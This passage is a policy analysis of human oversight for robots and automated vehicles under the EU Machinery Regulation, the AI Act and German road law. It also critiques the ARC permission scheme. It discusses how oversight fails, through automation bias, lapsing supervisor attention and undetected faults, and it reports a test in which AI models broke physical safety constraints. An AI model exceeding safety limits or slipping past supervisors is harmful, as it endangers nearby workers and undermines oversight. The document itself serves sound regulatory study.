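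If a warehouse robot runs over a worker's foot, the one-year record should show whether the robot's detection software registered the worker and how it responded. The record does not have to show why the route planner chose that aisle, unless route planning is part of a safety function. It also might not show that a supervisor pressed "start" ten seconds earlier, which an investigator would want to know.

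Both records exist only to demonstrate that the machine conforms to Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The section gives the injured worker no right to see them. These provisions are much narrower than the ethical black box or the investigator levels of IEEE 7001.

In January, industry groups asked for the five-year log and the rules against tampering to be postponed because the relevant standards were not due until late in the year (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). In April the Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

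### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main design requirements to "high-risk" systems. AI in a machine is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component of that product or the product itself. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use.

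As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

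The power to override is hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation. If a robot's detection network registers a person ahead, but the supervisor can see that it is a coat on a hook, Article 14 of the AI Act suggests that the supervisor should be able to overrule the network. But Section 3.3 of the Machinery Regulation requires the robot to keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so it would stay where it is until somebody moved the coat.

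The two laws were originally going to apply side by side. The European Union changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so that Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

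Makers should benefit because they won't have to assess the same component under two laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect on safety will depend on what the Commission writes. Until it does, authorities will presume that makers comply if they follow the AI Act's technical standards, where these exist. But for about 18 months from January 2027, makers will have to build the supervisory function without any binding equivalent of Article 14.

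Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty seems to have disappeared altogether, because Article 26 is not among the articles that the Commission must carry over. The Machinery Regulation mainly governs the machines companies sell, and leaves member states to protect the workers who use them. Whether a warehouse supervisor has any training will therefore depend largely on national workplace law.

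### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a technical supervisor is responsible for them. The supervisor is a qualified person who can intervene remotely but doesn't have to watch constantly. When a vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres that would let it continue, and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or switch the driving system off.

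For example, suppose a lorry is unloading in the only lane, beside a solid line. The automated vehicle stops and proposes to cross the line. The supervisor studies the pictures and approves, and the vehicle drives itself around the lorry.

This supervisor has more influence over the vehicle's path than the supervisor in the Machinery Regulation does. A likely reason is that a stopped car can block an ambulance, so somebody has to be able to get it moving, whereas a robot stopped in a warehouse aisle is usually only a nuisance.

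The German arrangement might also have helped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, because a proposal to drive past the school bus would have shown Waymo's agent the consequence of the answer. The agent could still have made the wrong decision, and a car that misclassifies the signals as off won't detect a rule violation and may never contact the agent.

### One warehouse robot under these rules

The table uses the example of a hypothetical warehouse with 30 wheeled robots that carry shelves among human workers and use a camera network to detect people. It shows what the maker must build and what the warehouse will need as a result.

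| The maker builds | Annex III section | The warehouse needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of people and obstacles, a protected enclosure, or both | 3.3.3 | Somebody to keep the floor as the maker assumed |
| Limits that keep each robot to its task and area | 1.2.1, 3.6.3.3 | A layout that matches the instructions |
| A supervisor's display with alerts and three orders | 3.2.4 | A supervisor on duty while the robots run |
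| Safety functions that keep working during remote orders | 3.3 | Somebody who can walk to a stuck robot |
| Safe behaviour when power or network fails | 1.2.6 | A plan for 30 robots stopping at once |
| Records lasting one and five years | 1.2.1 | Somebody who can retrieve them |
| Protection against tampering, and evidence of software changes | 1.1.9 | Control over who may update the robots |

The right-hand column follows from the design rather than from explicit duties. Section 3.2.4 sets no supervision ratio and no qualifications, so the warehouse has to work out its own staffing. If each robot gets stuck twice in an eight-hour shift, and each time somebody needs six minutes to reach and free it, the 30 robots take up

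30 × 2 × 6 = 360 minutes,

or 75 per cent of one person's shift. (These numbers are invented.) That exceeds the 70 per cent workload above which people's performance tends to fall, and somebody who is freeing a robot can't watch the display. This warehouse should have at least two people on duty.

The maker must also find out who has to assess the detection network. If the network has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and performs a safety function, an outside body must take part in the assessment. The wording doesn't make clear whether this includes a network that the maker trains once and then freezes. For other devices that detect people, the maker can assess its own product if it fully applies official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Software that only shortens the robots' routes is not a safety component under the amended AI Act, unless its failure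 could endanger somebody. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid being classified as one.

### Six wrong assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes common mistakes about human supervision in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper mostly covers decisions such as exam grades and welfare payments, but some of its examples involve vehicles.

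A robot can meet conditions its designers did not foresee. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The Machinery Regulation addresses this risk fairly well by confining a robot to a defined task and space. A warehouse is also easier to control than a motorway, although clear packing film hanging from a shelf might be as hard to detect as that truck.

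The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person when something unusual happens. Section 3.2.4 relies on this assumption, since it requires alerts about unforeseen situations. A robot can't report a problem that it hasn't recognised, and even detectors built for the purpose often miss failures on new tasks. Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the maker must come as close as possible. A robot that misses some problems could therefore be legal, and the warehouse might not know how many it misses. The EDPS recommends that systems give their operators confidence scores, which section 3.2.4 doesn't require.

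Automation also affects human judgement, despite the assumption that it doesn't. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Article 14 addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone probably won't protect a supervisor who sees "path clear" next to the start button, since even years of experience didn't protect the radiologists. Showing the camera picture before the robot's assessment might help more.

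A decision can still be automated even if a person signs it off. In Durham, police officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they often followed an algorithm's risk score. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person supervises it.

The remaining two assumptions concern authority and teamwork. Overseers may have the power to intervene but not use it because they fear the consequences of being wrong. A supervisor who stops 30 robots at the busiest hour for a false alarm will have to explain it to a manager. Section 3.2.4 gives the supervisor a stop button but no protection from the manager. The duty to give overseers authority and support is in Article 26, which no longer applies.

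A human and a machine together also don't always do better than either alone, although people tend to assume they do. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after an automatic system unexpectedly pushed the nose down and poorly trained pilots struggled to override it. The Machinery Regulation divides the work more clearly, and a supervisor who distrusts a robot can stop it, which a pilot can't do in mid-air. But section 3.2.4 doesn't cover the training that those pilots lacked.

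### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker must show that a machine is fit for sale. The regulation doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular robot is ready for a particular job in a particular building. Eide and Holt propose adding that decision in ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance).

ARC has three stages. First, a Google DeepMind benchmark called ASIMOV tests whether the AI model respects physical safety limits. An independent body then tests the whole robot, including whether it recognises when it should not act. If a care home resident asks for insulin, the robot should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the request. Finally, the site's operator and a named responsible person authorise one robot for one class of task at one site. The same robot could need constant supervision in a care home but little in a warehouse.

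A robot also loses a level of autonomy automatically if its record falls below the required standard. A near miss or minor injury suspends the permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it. When something goes wrong during a task, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If it gets out of trouble by luck rather than by following these steps, that counts against it.

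The evidence for ARC is thin so far. Eide and Holt rely mainly on a 2025 test in which, they report, every leading AI model broke physical safety constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced the ones they name. Even if the figure still held, it would show only that a robot needs more than a capable model, not that ARC selects safe robots. They base their limit on robots that physically help people on a 2022 study of older people's perceptions, which is better evidence of what people will accept than of how often robots fail. Their example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home, is hypothetical, and they report no trial of the whole scheme.

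The main threshold, at most one intervention in 400 supervised hours, is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a robot really needs two in that time, twice the limit, and that they occur at random. The chance that it needs none or only one during the trial is

e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 41%.

Two in five such robots would therefore pass. A 2,400-hour trial with the same limit on the rate would reduce that share to about 5 per cent, but it would take 300 eight-hour shifts.

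The number of interventions also depends on how closely the supervisor is watching. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention intervenes less, which makes the robot look better, and attention is likely to lapse over 400 uneventful hours. Planting faults and recording whether the supervisor catches them could show how far to trust the count. The same method would suit a test of drone coordinators.
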